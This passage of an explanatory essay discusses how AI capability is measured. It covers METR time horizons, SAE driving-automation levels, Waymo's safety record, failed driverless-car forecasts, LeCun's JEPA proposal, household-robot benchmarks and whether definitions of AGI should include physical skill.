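Multiplying the length of a task by the same factor does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid rise in time horizons between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from crossing this easier range, but the growth since then did not.

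### Why the newest models are hard to measure

METR can estimate the length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails enough tasks. The larger set has 31 long tasks, up from 14, but the best models now solve most of the set. When few failures remain, small choices in the analysis have large effects. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in its statistical model had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable. The entry for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and readers cannot tell from the table whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

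Longer tasks are expensive to create because skilled people have to be paid to spend days or weeks on each one. METR released a new set in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the set includes more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are estimates. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

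These failures differ from the ones in Apple's experiment. Splitting a task into steps and voting on each one can correct occasional mistakes, but only if the model is usually right. If the model has poor judgement about which tests are worth building, taking more votes will reproduce that poor judgement. Reinforcement learning would require a program that can quickly grade research ideas, and programs can't do that.

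The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's original tasks greatly overstate how well models do ordinary work, because the tasks had to be ones a computer could mark. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google that imply much shorter horizons, especially at 80 per cent reliability. At that level, he reports, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Workplace data are also biased, because employees choose which jobs to hand over and may give better models harder ones. But the gap he describes is what one would expect if models have become reliable mainly at work that a program can check.

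## Driving levels, robots and competence in the physical world

Driving requires a long series of decisions, and a single mistake can kill someone. Engineers have graded driving systems on a scale from 0 to 5 since 2014, and DeepMind's researchers took the idea of levels partly from this scale. The current version is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers mostly in the vehicle and aerospace industries.

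### What the six levels grade

The scale divides driving into steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the road, and making the car safe when something goes wrong. A system's level depends on which of these jobs it takes over from the driver and whether it does them only under certain conditions.

| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No automation | At most warns or brakes briefly | Drives |
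| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Drives, within set conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | High automation | Drives and handles failures, within set conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Full automation | Drives and handles failures wherever a typical driver could | Nothing |

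The set conditions can include particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A level 5 car has no such limits, but it may still pull over in a flood or a white-out, as a sensible driver would.

The manufacturer assigns a driving level according to what it designed the system to do, not how well the system drives. SAE International notes that no set of tests could determine the level. A car designed for level 5 would still be level 5 if it met a road it could not handle. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 car that copes with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more advanced technology than they do.

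The step from level 4 to level 5 is the difference between narrow and general competence within a single task. The system does all the driving at both levels, but at level 4 it only has to handle the conditions it was designed for, however limited, while at level 5 it must handle all conditions in which a typical person can reasonably drive. A shuttle on a one-mile track and a taxi that could manage 99 per cent of human driving would both be at level 4. The scale therefore has the same weakness as DeepMind's matrix, which puts systems of very different breadth in one column.

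### Four forecasts

People in the industry have often predicted when driverless cars would arrive. These four forecasts were specific enough to check.

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Google's driverless-car project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
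| August 2016 | Mark Fields of Ford: Ford will have level 4 cars without steering wheels in commercial service in 2021 | Ford never launched them, and Argo AI, the developer it had backed, closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove almost all of them in 2021 |
| July 2020 | Elon Musk of Tesla: the basic functionality for level 5 will be complete that year | Tesla's system still needed a driver's supervision at the end of 2020, and no level 5 car had appeared by late 2026 |

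All four forecasts were too optimistic, by different amounts. Brin's required only a service in one city, and he was off by three years. Ford was wrong about its own cars, though Waymo had a level 4 service running before Ford's deadline. Zimmer's and Musk's forecasts required driverless cars to work at a huge scale or almost everywhere, and both were much further off. Four famous forecasts cannot show how accurate the industry was on average, but they illustrate how easily people mistake competence in some places for competence in general.

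### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in 15 American markets. It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that California's regulator recorded about 1.5 million driverless Waymo rides in September.

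Waymo appears considerably safer than human drivers in the conditions it has chosen. The company compared its record with theirs over 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres for Waymo and 2.34 for human drivers, a difference of 82 per cent. The human figure includes an allowance for crashes not reported to the police, which Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts at 32 per cent. Without that allowance, the difference would still be about 75 per cent.

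Independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', Clubic reports.

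Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and covers areas where it hardly ever snows. Its cars also haven't yet driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths. American traffic kills a little over one person per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that the comparison sets Waymo's modern cars against human drivers who may be distracted or driving old vehicles. They think the result mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Their objection matters for judging whether the software has better judgement than an attentive person, but it matters less to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi.

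Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California between July and September, which Hubbard calculates as about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles. Under the SAE definitions, a level 4 car can have a remote assistant, but it cannot depend on a remote person to take over when something fails. The help is therefore compatible with level 4, though the software does not yet handle every situation alone.

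Waymo can also narrow the conditions in which its cars operate. It stopped using freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and in November it took its cars off all American freeways again after traffic incidents, according to Fox 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. Trained specialists are still testing the cars on freeways. Freeways are an ordinary part of human driving, so a service that avoids them is short of level 5. Other limits are harder to interpret, because a company may stay out of a city for commercial reasons or because officials there object. No robotaxi operator claims to have reached level 5.

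### LeCun's teenager

After Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun replied on 22 November that it was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV, 2026). He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, but level 5 cars still do not exist, even though Musk's company has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

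The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could more easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts than match a one-year-old at perception and movement. His explanation was that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning had evolved recently.

One reply to LeCun was that the teenager had 17 years of training. This is a fair correction, because the 20 hours build on everything the teenager already knows about objects, distances and other people. But 17 years contain about 100,000 waking hours, so a billion hours of driving data would still be 10,000 times as much, and almost none of the teenager's hours were spent driving. LeCun thinks machines lack this ability to use general experience in a new task. In Chollet's terms, the teenager has a lot of relevant prior knowledge, some of it from evolution,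 which neither side's count of hours includes.

Another reply was that superhuman driverless cars already carry customers, so it does not matter whether anyone calls them level 5. The crash figures support the claim that the cars are superhuman, but whether the label matters depends on what one wants to know. A city deciding whether to admit Waymo needs to know how the cars perform on its streets. LeCun was asking how broadly machines can drive and how much data they need to learn, which cannot be determined from safe rides in 15 markets.

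Most teenagers fall short of level 5 after 20 hours of driving, which weakens LeCun's example. New drivers crash much more often than experienced ones, and few parents would send a beginner across a mountain pass in snow. Inefficient learning also doesn't imply that current methods will never reach level 5. A company with enough money could extend its service city by city until little of H remained. That would show that current methods can produce a level 5 car, but it wouldn't refute LeCun's claim that they learn far less efficiently than people.

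### Predicting abstract states

In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) as a remedy. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including unpredictable details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA first converts its input into an abstract description, which can omit such details, and then makes predictions about that description.

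The system has an encoder, E, that turns an observation x into a list of numbers, and a predictor, P. To learn the effects of actions, it reduces the error

‖P(E(x₁), a) − E(x₂)‖

where x₁ is the scene before an action a, and x₂ is the scene afterwards. The encoder could cheat by giving the same description of everything, which would make the error zero and the system useless. Designers prevent this in several ways. One is to calculate E(x₂) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder that training does not adjust directly.

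Once trained, the system can plan from a picture of the desired result. It predicts the outcomes of many possible actions and chooses those whose outcome is closest to the description of the goal. It then acts, observes the result and plans again.

The best-known demonstration is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. They trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The model controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its data. It picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and for these tasks it needed pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal.

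V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from 62 hours of recordings, which is encouraging evidence for LeCun's approach. But it also trained on a million hours of video, about ten times a 17-year-old's waking life, so it doesn't match human efficiency either. Moving a cup is also much easier than driving, and nobody has yet shown a JEPA driving in traffic as well as Waymo's cars do. LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and still considers language models a dead end, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.

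If JEPA succeeded, it would be debatable whether it counted as a conceptual breakthrough, as it is with reasoning models. JEPA uses neural networks, pretraining on large amounts of data, and prediction, as current methods do. It differs in what the network predicts and in using those predictions for planning.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Robots that combine a pretrained vision and language model with training on movement have made progress without JEPA. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested one such model, π0.5, in homes it had not seen in training, on jobs such as putting dishes in a sink and making a bed. The company also varied the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100, the robot did almost as well in a new home as a version trained in that home. This suggests that more varied data can produce some of the generality LeCun finds missing.

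That November the company used reinforcement learning to improve a later model, roughly halving its failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. One robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and another made espresso for 13 hours. The espresso robot had practised its task, so its 13-hour run was better evidence of reliability than of the ability Chollet had in mind, which was making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

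Broader tests gave much lower scores. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which Stanford researchers organised, set 50 household jobs in a simulated home and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The winning system scored 26 per cent, although entrants had 10,000 demonstrations of the same jobs to learn from. Simulated contact between objects can be unrealistic, so the score is only a rough guide to performance in real homes.

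Errors accumulate in housework too. With an 80 per cent success rate per object and no second attempts, a robot would clear a table of ten objects only 11 per cent of the time. Demonstrations can hide such problems, especially if a person is helping. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried 1X's household robot NEO in October 2025, a human operator controlled it remotely throughout.

These results are at least a year old, and robots have probably improved since. They support LeCun's comparison with an eight-year-old for the robots of 2025, but they don't show that robots need a new principle to catch up. Language models could learn from text that people had already written, whereas developers have to collect most data on robot movement themselves, one machine at a time. Most robots also lack the fine touch and flexibility of a child's fingers. Better data and hardware might close much of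 the gap.

### Whether AGI needs physical skill

Some definitions of AGI, including DeepMind's levels and the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, leave out physical tasks, partly because performance on them also depends on hardware. A physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent, and a clumsy robot may have a good controller but poor motors. A system without a body could also transform office work and research before any robot could clean a bathroom.

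Whether a definition includes physical tasks can decide whether a system meets it. AI Impacts' standard covers every task, so a system that could prove theorems and run companies would still fail if it could not look after a toddler or repair a roof. The same system could qualify under a purely cognitive definition. OpenAI's 2018 definition falls between these, because the result depends on how much economically valuable work is physical.

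Driving requires both physical and cognitive skill. A computer can already turn a steering wheel and press a brake as precisely as a person can, so the remaining difficulty is mostly in perception, prediction and judgement, such as working out whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road. If a definition of AGI excludes physical skill, a robot's poor dexterity therefore doesn't count against it, but a car's failure to understand an unfamiliar street still does. However, driving is only one task, so a system that cannot drive everywhere could still meet a definition that requires competence at most cognitive tasks.
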